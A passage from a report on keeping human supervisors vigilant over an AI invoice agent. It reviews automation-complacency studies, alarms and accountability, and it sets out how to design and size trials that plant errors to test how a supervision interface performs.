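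Doing the task may have reminded people what a failure looks like, or the change may have made them pay attention to the engines again. The experiment can't separate these explanations. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduces both the loss of monitoring and its recovery with a simple simulated learning network. The network has no motives, so we don't need laziness to explain why people stop checking, or a renewed sense of duty to explain why they start again.

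The timing of help and of handing tasks back seems to matter a great deal. In *Adaptive Aiding and Adaptive Task Allocation Enhance Human-Machine Interaction*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn had 24 pilots fly an hour-long simulation with a demanding start, a quiet middle and a demanding end. One group got the engine task back for ten minutes in the quiet middle and had help with steering in the busy periods. A second group got the engine task back during a busy period and had the steering help in the quiet one. A third group had neither.

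The pilots whose work was matched to their workload caught significantly more automation failures than either of the other groups, including in the last 20 minutes, and they found the hour less tiring. The pilots with the reversed schedule did no better than those who got nothing. The researchers attribute the good result in the last 20 minutes to a lasting benefit of manual work. But those pilots were also getting help with steering then, which may have left them more attention for the engines.

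Frequent switching has its own drawback. Hadley, Prinzel and colleagues had nine people do a tracking task that switched between automatic and manual control (*Behavioral, Subjective, and Psychophysiological Correlates of Various Schedules of Short-Cycle Automation*).

| Time between switches | Average tracking error | Error in the first five seconds after taking over |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 10.9 | 23.3 |
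| 30 seconds | 13.7 | 19.3 |
| 60 seconds | 14.0 | 17.8 |

People did best overall with the fastest switching, but did worst just after each handover. They found the work significantly easier with the 60-second cycle. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) identifies such drops in performance after handovers as the reason cycling is a problem as a long-term strategy. Cabrall and colleagues also describe a driving experiment by Merat and colleagues in which people controlled the car better when it returned control on a fixed schedule than when it returned control because they had looked away from the road.

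*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concludes that systems that change how much they automate generally improve performance. It says these systems also help operators recognize and recover from automation failures, though research on this point is limited.

For an invoice agent, returning work to the manager could mean having them process the first five invoices each morning without seeing the agent's recommendation. This keeps the manager in practice at judging invoices. A fixed time avoids surprise handovers, but the morning works only if it is a quiet part of the manager's day. If processing an invoice by hand takes six minutes and reviewing one takes two, this adds 20 minutes a day.

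### Alarms that check whether anyone is there

Ships use a bridge watch alarm to make sure that the officer on duty hasn't fallen asleep or collapsed. Under the International Maritime Organization's standard, it works as follows:

1. A timer runs silently for between 3 and 12 minutes, depending on the setting.
2. When it runs out, a light flashes on the bridge.
3. If nobody resets the timer within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge.
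4. If nobody resets it within another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds where the master or a backup officer can hear it.
5. If there is still no response after a further 90 seconds, an alarm calls other crew members. On larger ships, this last delay can be up to three minutes, to give the backup officer time to reach the bridge.

The officer resets the timer with a single action, such as pressing a button. If the timer is at its longest setting and the officer falls ill just after a reset, the bridge could go unattended for twelve and a half minutes before anyone elsewhere hears an alarm. At 14 knots, a ship covers almost three nautical miles in that time.

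The alarm is a sensible protection against an empty bridge or a sleeping officer, but pressing its button shows only that someone is there and awake. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* were awake and working while their ship drifted off course. They could have reset an alarm with a 12-minute timer more than 160 times in the 33 and a half hours before the grounding without once comparing the GPS with another source.

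Cars have a similar problem. When Cabrall and colleagues reviewed partly automated cars on sale in about 2017, most of the systems monitored the driver's attention through the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane. Tesla's system displayed a message to hold the wheel, began beeping about 15 seconds later, and after 30 seconds disabled automatic steering for the rest of the drive and slowed the car. These measures can get a driver's hands back on the wheel, but the driver may still be thinking about something else. Cadillac's driver-facing camera came closer to measuring attention, but people can look straight at evidence without taking it in, as some AutoCAMS participants did.

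An employer would learn little from a pop-up asking an invoice manager "Are you still reviewing?", because each approval already shows that the manager is present. A better question would ask for a detail from the original documents, such as the quantity on the delivery record. The agent's memo must not include that detail, or the manager could copy it from there. Even a correct answer would show only that the manager had checked one number on one invoice.

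### Alarms that hand over a decision

A handover alarm alerts the supervisor when the automation detects a problem. The alarm helps only if the supervisor still takes alarms seriously and has time to understand the situation.

The cruise ship *Viking Sky* nearly ran aground off Norway in March 2019 with 1,373 people on board. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) reconstructs the probable events from early reports. Between five and nine that morning, the generators set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. Engine control room staff acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm close to shore, the automation shut the generators down to protect them, and the ship lost all propulsion. The engine crew restored power about ten minutes before the ship would have run aground.

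After eighteen alarms had cleared on their own, the crew may well have learned that this alarm didn't matter. The automation also took the decisive step without prompting anyone to decide whether that step could wait until the ship reached sheltered water, half an hour away.

Porathe proposes a screen for remote operators that gives them only what they need to catch up quickly:

- a colored border that shows whether they have to act
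- a picture of the kind of situation, such as another ship approaching from the left
- the weather, visibility and time of day where the ship is
- the automation's analysis, the action it recommends and the alternatives
- a countdown to the moment when the ship will act on its own

The operator can choose another action with a click. If nobody answers, perhaps because the connection has failed, the ship carries out its own plan. Porathe's main rule is that the automation must never hand the ship to someone unprepared. Each operator would therefore have a readiness level, which the ship would use to judge how long that person may need to respond. Someone watching a single ship in a narrow channel might need seconds, while someone who has been busy with another vessel might need minutes.

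Porathe proposes this design but doesn't test it with operators. The countdown is its most useful feature for people who design AI agents, because it shows operators what will happen if they do nothing. The recommended action is riskier, because the automation may have misread the situation and an operator under time pressure may accept the recommendation before looking at the evidence.

The right default when a supervisor doesn't respond depends on the task. A system steering a ship through a busy channel has to keep making decisions, but an invoice can wait. If an agent asks about a doubtful vendor and nobody replies, it should hold the payment, even if that means a late fee. The manager still has to check invoices that don't trigger an alarm.

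### Making people answer for their checks

People might check more carefully if they expect to have to justify their decisions. Le and Kunz (2026) tested this in six experiments with 1,370 participants in *When humans stop thinking*. Each participant imagined working in a service job and reviewed something an AI had written, such as a social media post, a refund report or a clinic schedule. Every experiment included a factual error that participants could find by comparing the AI's text with information they had just read. In one, the AI told customers that a car offer was valid in the showroom when it was valid only online.

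Some participants read that they were responsible for verifying the AI's work thoroughly, that a manager would review it, and that they would have to justify their decisions. The others read that they were responsible only for basic verification and that nobody would review the result.

In all six experiments, people who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency. In the first three, each extra point of complacency raised the odds of accepting a wrong output by 40% to 75%. The researchers conclude that a lack of accountability is the main cause of complacency toward AI.

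The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. In the first three experiments, Le and Kunz found no significant direct link between accountability and accepting wrong output, only an indirect one through the complacency score. Their analyses also seem to be based on how accountable people said they felt, not which instructions they received. People who feel accountable may be more careful anyway, so this finding is closer to a correlation than an experimental result.

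The effect would be modest even if the whole chain were causal. In the car-offer experiment, the instructions changed how accountable people felt by 2.8 points. Multiplying that by the coefficients for the chain's two links gives a change in log-odds of 2.8 × 0.29 × 0.34 ≈ 0.28. Feeling 2.8 points less accountable would then raise a person's chance of accepting the error from 50% to about 57%.

The two sets of instructions differed in more than accountability. One required thorough checking and the other required only a basic check, so some participants may have checked less because they were following the employer's instructions.

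The last three experiments looked at working conditions:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Task | Feeling less accountable went with more complacency mainly when the procedure was complex and other urgent work was waiting |
| Team | Complacent people were less willing to check the AI's output when their work depended on teammates, but not when they worked independently |
| Organization | Complacent people were more inclined to accept wrong output when the employer judged them on following procedure, but not when it judged them on results |

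The experiments found no detectable effect of simpler tasks, working alone or being judged on results when each was considered on its own, so they give employers little reason to adopt these conditions. Judging people on results, for example, removed the link between complacency and accepting errors, but it didn't make the average participant less inclined to accept them. The last three experiments also mainly measured how willing or inclined people were to do things, which may differ from what they would do under a real workload.

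*The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* describes an earlier experiment, a process-control simulation in which instructions made some participants feel more engaged and accountable than others. When their diagnostic aid failed, participants did significantly worse, and the instructions made comparatively little difference.

Accountability probably works best when it gives people something specific to do. Telling a manager "You are responsible for these payments" adds little if wrong payments stay hidden for a year. An employer could have a colleague examine a few approved invoices each week and ask the manager to show which lines they compared. This exposes errors while the manager still remembers the case. It also keeps responsibility with a named person, which is important because some managers assigned themselves less responsibility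 when their firm called the agent an employee.

### How the measures compare

| Measure | What the supervisor does | What improved | How long the gain lasted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with failures | Looks for the kinds of failure already seen | Detection of that kind of failure | Through a 100-minute test | A few hours of training |
| Planted errors with feedback | Finds known errors during normal work | Willingness to report rare targets, in simulated baggage searches | Into later periods without feedback | Time to prepare and review them, and a risk of resentment |
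| Returning a task | Does the work by hand for a while | Detection of automation failures | About 40 minutes | Extra work, and errors just after a handover |
| Presence alarm | Presses a button or holds a wheel | Nothing shown here beyond proof of presence | Until the next reset | Little, apart from interruptions |
| Handover alarm | Responds to a problem the system has found | Untested in the form Porathe proposes | Unknown | Design work, and false alarms |
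| Accountability | Expects to justify decisions | Complacency scores, with weak evidence on errors | Not tested beyond one task | Time for reviews |

Giving supervisors experience of failure has the best support, because several experiments in different settings had similar results and measured detection directly. Returning a task to the supervisor has the next best support. Accountability is sensible for other reasons, but a firm shouldn't rely on it to keep supervisors attentive.

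### A recommended combination for one case

A manager might review 60 invoices a day from an agent that gets about 1% of them wrong. The manager has other work and no second reviewer, and must approve every payment before it goes out. The combination of measures below is a judgment based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Before starting, the manager spends half a day reviewing packets that contain every known kind of agent failure, including cases where the agent should have asked for help and didn't. The manager gets the answer after each one.
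2. Each morning, the manager processes five invoices without seeing the agent's recommendation, including at least one from a new vendor.
3. The firm plants about one error a day at random, tells the manager the result the same day and keeps the scores out of pay decisions.
4. A written rule states which documents the manager must compare for each kind of invoice. Once a week, a colleague goes through three approved invoices with the manager.
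5. If the agent asks a question and nobody answers, the payment stays on hold.

If the manual invoices add 20 minutes a day and the planted error adds three, the total is 23 minutes, or about 5% of an eight-hour day. A firm that pays small, recurring bills may lose less to errors than this time is worth, and it could drop the manual invoices first. A firm that sends large payments to new vendors should probably have the manager handle all of those payments without the agent's recommendation.

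## Testing an interface before and after it is put to use

Most experiments on names, faces and voices used students, games or short tasks, so they can't show how a particular firm's managers will respond to a particular agent. A firm can find out by running a trial in which managers review the same packets, containing known errors, and only the agent's presentation changes.

*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* offers a precedent for this kind of testing. It reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted, a task close to invoice processing. Both the information they received beforehand and the design of the display significantly affected how well they found errors.

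### Varying the features separately

The labels in the "AI employee" experiment changed several things at once, so a firm should vary each feature separately. Eight versions are enough for four features:

| Version | Name | Role label | Delivery | Stated track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | AI tool | Text | New |
| 2 | Daniel | AI employee | Text | New |
| 3 | Daniel | AI tool | Text and voice | New |
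| 4 | Daniel | AI tool | Text | Six months |
| 5 | None | AI employee | Text and voice | New |
| 6 | None | AI employee | Text | Six months |
| 7 | None | AI tool | Text and voice | Six months |
| 8 | Daniel | AI employee | Text and voice | Six months |

Each feature appears in half of the versions, and equally often with and without each of the others. The firm estimates the effect of the name by comparing everyone who had versions 2, 3, 4 or 8 with everyone else. The voice should only read aloud what is already on the screen, so that no version has less information. The sentence about who prepared the work should also be the same in every version.

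The eight versions can't distinguish the effects of some combinations of features. If a name does harm only when it comes with a job title, the result will look the same as harm from a voice combined with a long track record. A firm that suspects a particular combination should build all 16 possible versions, which takes more programming but not more managers.

Managers should get their versions at random, within groups that do similar work. Wiles and colleagues grouped managers by field, by how often they review other people's work and by how often they use AI. They also had each manager check a short document about a week earlier, which let the researchers adjust for how good each manager already was at finding errors.

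### Keeping the agent's work identical

A live agent might write a different memo each time, so the firm should record its output once and show everyone the same recording. It is best to add errors afterward with ordinary software, because a language model may refuse to write them. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) told a language model five times to state a falsehood about a document. It refused every time, and sometimes explained why, which gave the planted error away.

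The planted errors should include cases where the agent failed to raise a problem it should have raised. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people watched several automated displays at once and overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A trial with only false alarms planted would therefore overstate how well supervisors catch errors.

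Some errors are also far harder to find than others. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the silent defects depending on the task, and the pilot hadn't shown how large this difference would be. Each error should therefore appear equally often in every version, and equally often early and late in the test. Otherwise, a run of hard errors late in the test could be mistaken for falling attention.

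Peh and colleagues recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that people can't score well by doubting everything. For example, a trial using invoices could include a correct packet with a large price rise that the supplier had announced.

Managers might also hand the checking to another AI. When Peh and colleagues gave their model both a draft and its source, it corrected every planted error in all 15 runs. A manager who pastes each packet into a chatbot could score highly without reading anything. The trial should allow only the tools that managers have at work and log their use.

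### Rare errors, long sessions and other work

A short trial with many errors will probably overstate how well people notice them, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a baggage search in which people missed four times as large a share of targets at 1% prevalence as at 50%.

If the agent gets 2% of invoices wrong, a manager has to review 250 packets to encounter five errors. At 60 packets a day, that takes just over four days, so the trial is best run over an ordinary working week. Putting all five errors into one day's 60 packets would raise the error rate to about 8%.

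Managers should keep answering email and taking calls during the trial, because competing work is one of the best-supported causes of missed failures. If the firm supplies these tasks, it should use the same ones for every version.

When testing an interface, it is enough to give managers the same feedback they would get at work, and no more, because extra feedback may make them more reluctant to report rare problems. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare (g = −1.80, a very large effect), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they were right, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that nothing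 was there. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

A long run of correct output might matter as well as the average error rate. A research plan from Kennesaw State University, dated May 2026, would test this with 200 people who look for simulated phishing messages with an AI's help. It predicts that after a streak of correct answers, people will stop analyzing each case, judge by habit and miss the AI's eventual mistake. That prediction could fail, because in AutoCAMS, the life-support simulation, people didn't accept wrong diagnoses significantly more often after a longer run of correct ones. Nobody has run the experiment yet, so it can't support the governance changes the plan recommends, such as moving accountability from operators to the people who design systems.

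An invoice trial can use this idea by planting some errors after short runs of correct packets and others after long runs. This tests how the track record a manager has experienced affects checking, which may differ from the effect of the track record shown on the screen.

### What to record

| Measure | Record for an invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Checks made | Which required documents the manager opened before deciding, and whether they could have exposed the error |
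| Errors caught | Share of planted errors that the manager flagged |
| False alarms | Share of correct packets that the manager flagged |
| Time to intervene | Time from when the evidence was available to when the manager acted |
| Correct intervention | Whether the action fixed the problem, such as holding a duplicate payment instead of changing its account code |

Counting people's checks is not enough to test an interface, because they can check the wrong things. In the coding experiment, participants went beyond the required check in about 91% of attempts both before and after they saw their first results. But they recognized the defect in 31% of attempts before and 54% after, because they aimed their checks better and understood the results better.

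The average time managers take to intervene can be misleading. Suppose nine of ten managers stop a bad payment with one version of the screen, taking 60 seconds on average, and five of ten stop it with another version, taking 40 seconds. The second version looks faster only because the average leaves out the people who never acted. A better measure is the share of managers who take the right action before the money leaves.

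### Why cheaper measures can't replace these

Trust questionnaires record what people believe about their own trust. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) reports a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea about an AI system each had used. Those who said their trust matched the system's performance also reported relying on it more. But Rehman didn't measure how well any of the systems performed and notes that the answers can't show whether anyone's trust was justified. Someone who wrongly believed that a poor system worked well could still report that their trust matched its performance.

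Other questionnaires try to identify people who are prone to complacency. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues revised an older questionnaire that asked about cash machines and other specific technologies. They tested ten new statements on 475 people online, and the answers formed two scales. One concerns using automation to reduce workload, and the other monitoring, with statements such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time."

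People who agreed more with the monitoring statements said they would monitor less in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car while busy (r = −0.38, or about 14% of the variation in their answers). The workload scale and the older questionnaire had no significant relationship with those answers. Merritt and colleagues didn't observe anyone monitoring a real system, so we don't know how well the monitoring statements predict missed errors. The statements also measure a person's general attitude, which a new avatar is unlikely to change. A firm could use them to check that the groups in a trial are similar at the start, but not to judge the interface.

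Viewing time also doesn't show how well people check for errors. The people who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them spent as long searching as people working alone, but found fewer of the defects the robot had missed.

Approval counts can't separate good supervision from bad. Suppose five of 250 payment packets are wrong. A manager who flags those five and a manager who flags five correct packets instead will both have approved 98%, but the second will have paid all the wrong ones.

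Asking the programmers how thoroughly they had checked was easy and did provide some information. Sixteen of them caught one silent defect and missed another. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on average for the defect they caught. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings weren't more thorough than others. The question might help a manager decide which packets need a second look, but it is a poor way to compare versions of a screen when different people used each version.

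### Telling reluctance from lost ability

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends comparing AI designs by sensitivity (d′) and criterion, which separate lost ability from reluctance to flag.

Suppose managers with the plain screen catch 80% of errors and flag 10% of correct packets. That gives:

d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.842 − (−1.282) = 2.12

A humanlike version that lowers detection to 70% could produce either of two patterns:

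| Screen | Errors caught | False alarms | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 10% | 0.842 + 1.282 | 2.12 |
| Humanlike, more reluctant | 70% | 5% | 0.524 + 1.645 | 2.17 |
| Humanlike, less able to tell | 70% | 10% | 0.524 + 1.282 | 1.81 |

If managers flag 70% of errors and 5% of correct work, they still tell the two apart as well as before, but they have become more reluctant to flag. A faster way to raise a query could help, as could an assurance that nobody will blame them for a needless one. If they flag 70% of errors and 10% of correct work, they have become worse at telling the two apart. They may need the original documents side by side, less competing work, or practice with the errors they missed. In both cases, if the loss appears only with the humanlike version, the simplest remedy is to remove the feature that caused it.

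Reluctance to raise queries isn't always harmful. In 1,000 packets with 20 errors, the reluctant managers miss six errors and raise 49 needless queries, while managers using the plain screen miss four and raise 98. The second group's extra caution catches two more errors but adds 49 needless queries, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than about 25 times as bad as a needless query.

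With few planted errors, some managers will catch all of them or flag no correct packets, and z is infinite for rates of 100% and 0%. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds one half to each count and one to each total. A manager who catches five of five errors and flags none of 245 correct packets then has rates of 5.5 ÷ 6 and 0.5 ÷ 246, which give a d′ of about 4.3. Missing one error would lower it to about 3.5. Individual scores are therefore too unstable for ranking managers, and the firm should estimate d′ from the whole group's decisions.

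### How many supervisors the trial needs

Suppose the firm wants to detect a fall from 80% to 70% of errors caught, with an 80% chance of finding it if it is real and a 5% chance of a false positive. If each supervisor meets one planted error, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number per group:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30)]² ÷ (0.80 − 0.70)²

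1. The value 0.75 is the average of the two rates. The values 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%.
2. The two terms in the brackets are 1.200 and 0.512, which add up to 1.712.
3. The square of 1.712 is 2.93. Dividing by 0.01 gives about 293.2, which rounds up to 294 supervisors.

Planting five errors per supervisor reduces this number, but not to a fifth, because a careful person tends to catch most of them and a careless person tends to miss most. If the correlation between two results from the same person is 0.2, the required number of errors grows by a factor of

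1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

The trial then needs 294 × 1.8 ÷ 5 ≈ 106 supervisors per group. Each additional error reduces that number by less, and even with unlimited errors the trial would need about 59 per group (294 × 0.2).

With the eight versions above, the firm can test all four features on the same 212 people, about 27 per version, because each feature appears in half of the versions. But testing four features gives up to about a 19% chance of at least one false positive, so the firm should choose in advance the feature it cares about most or set a stricter significance threshold.

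Detecting smaller effects takes far more people. Among managers at firms with AI agents on their org charts, the "AI employee" label lowered the share of errors caught from 37% to 30%. Detecting that drop would take about 713 supervisors per group if each reviewed one error, or 257 if each reviewed five. If the 200 people in the Kennesaw State plan were split into two equal groups and each person faced one AI failure, the study could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a fall from 80% to 62%.

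Showing that the gap widens with time takes a longer trial. Suppose detection falls from 80% to 70% with the plain screen and from 80% to 60% with the humanlike one, so the extra drop is 10 points. If each supervisor meets five errors early and five late, and the correlation is again 0.2, the number per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.16 + 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.24) × (1 − 0.2) ÷ (5 × 0.10²) ≈ 97

Each number in the second bracket is one detection rate multiplied by the matching miss rate, such as 0.80 × 0.20. At a 2% error rate, ten errors require 500 packets, which take a little over eight working days. If the errors fall at random times, the firm can compare mornings with afternoons and the first week with the second.

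Most firms don't have 200 managers who approve invoices. With 20 per group and five errors each, a trial can reliably detect only a fall of about 25 points, so a small trial that finds no difference doesn't show that the feature is harmless. If each manager instead uses the plain screen for one period and the humanlike one for another, in random order, a trial with about 47 people in total could detect a 10-point difference, with five errors under each version. Fewer people are needed because each person is compared with themselves, but habits from the first period can carry over into the second.

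### Checks after launch

A trial can't show what happens after six months, or after the vendor updates the model, so the firm has to keep measuring. Planting errors is the obvious way, but it can also change the performance being measured. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the fake weapons that airports use to measure screeners' performance also make targets more frequent.

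In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens of letters for a rare T or O. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that always held a target, with feedback, the students' detection of the other targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. A further experiment suggested that the improvement came from making targets seem more common and not from the feedback alone, so keeping the results from managers might not remove the effect.

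The benefit was also narrow. In another experiment, when all the planted targets were the same letter, people got no better at finding the other letter. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the frequently planted target and didn't inspect more of the screen. A firm that mostly plants price errors could therefore see its reviewers' scores rise while they still missed changed bank accounts.

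Several precautions make the result more honest:

- Plant errors rarely when the purpose is to measure attention, and more often only when the purpose is to raise it.
- Hold back some kinds of error and plant each of them only once. If managers catch far fewer of these than of the familiar ones, the usual score is too high.
- Give some managers more planted errors than others, at random, and see whether their detection rates differ.
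- Have a second person recheck a random sample of approved packets from the original documents, without seeing the agent's memo.

The last one measures the real errors that got through, but it requires checking many packets. If the second person finds no errors in 200 approved packets, the true error rate among approved packets could still be as high as about 1.5% (3 ÷ 200, a standard approximation for the upper 95% confidence limit).

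Monthly scores will also vary by chance. If 20 managers each meet four planted errors a month and catch 80% of them, the 95% margin is about 11 points either way, assuming the same correlation of 0.2. Several months in a row at 72% would therefore justify redesigning the screen, but a single month would not. Measurement should start again after an update to the agent, because the update can change both the errors the agent makes and how it writes about them. Leaving a few randomly chosen managers on the plain screen throughout would show whether a later fall in scores comes from the presentation or affects everyone.
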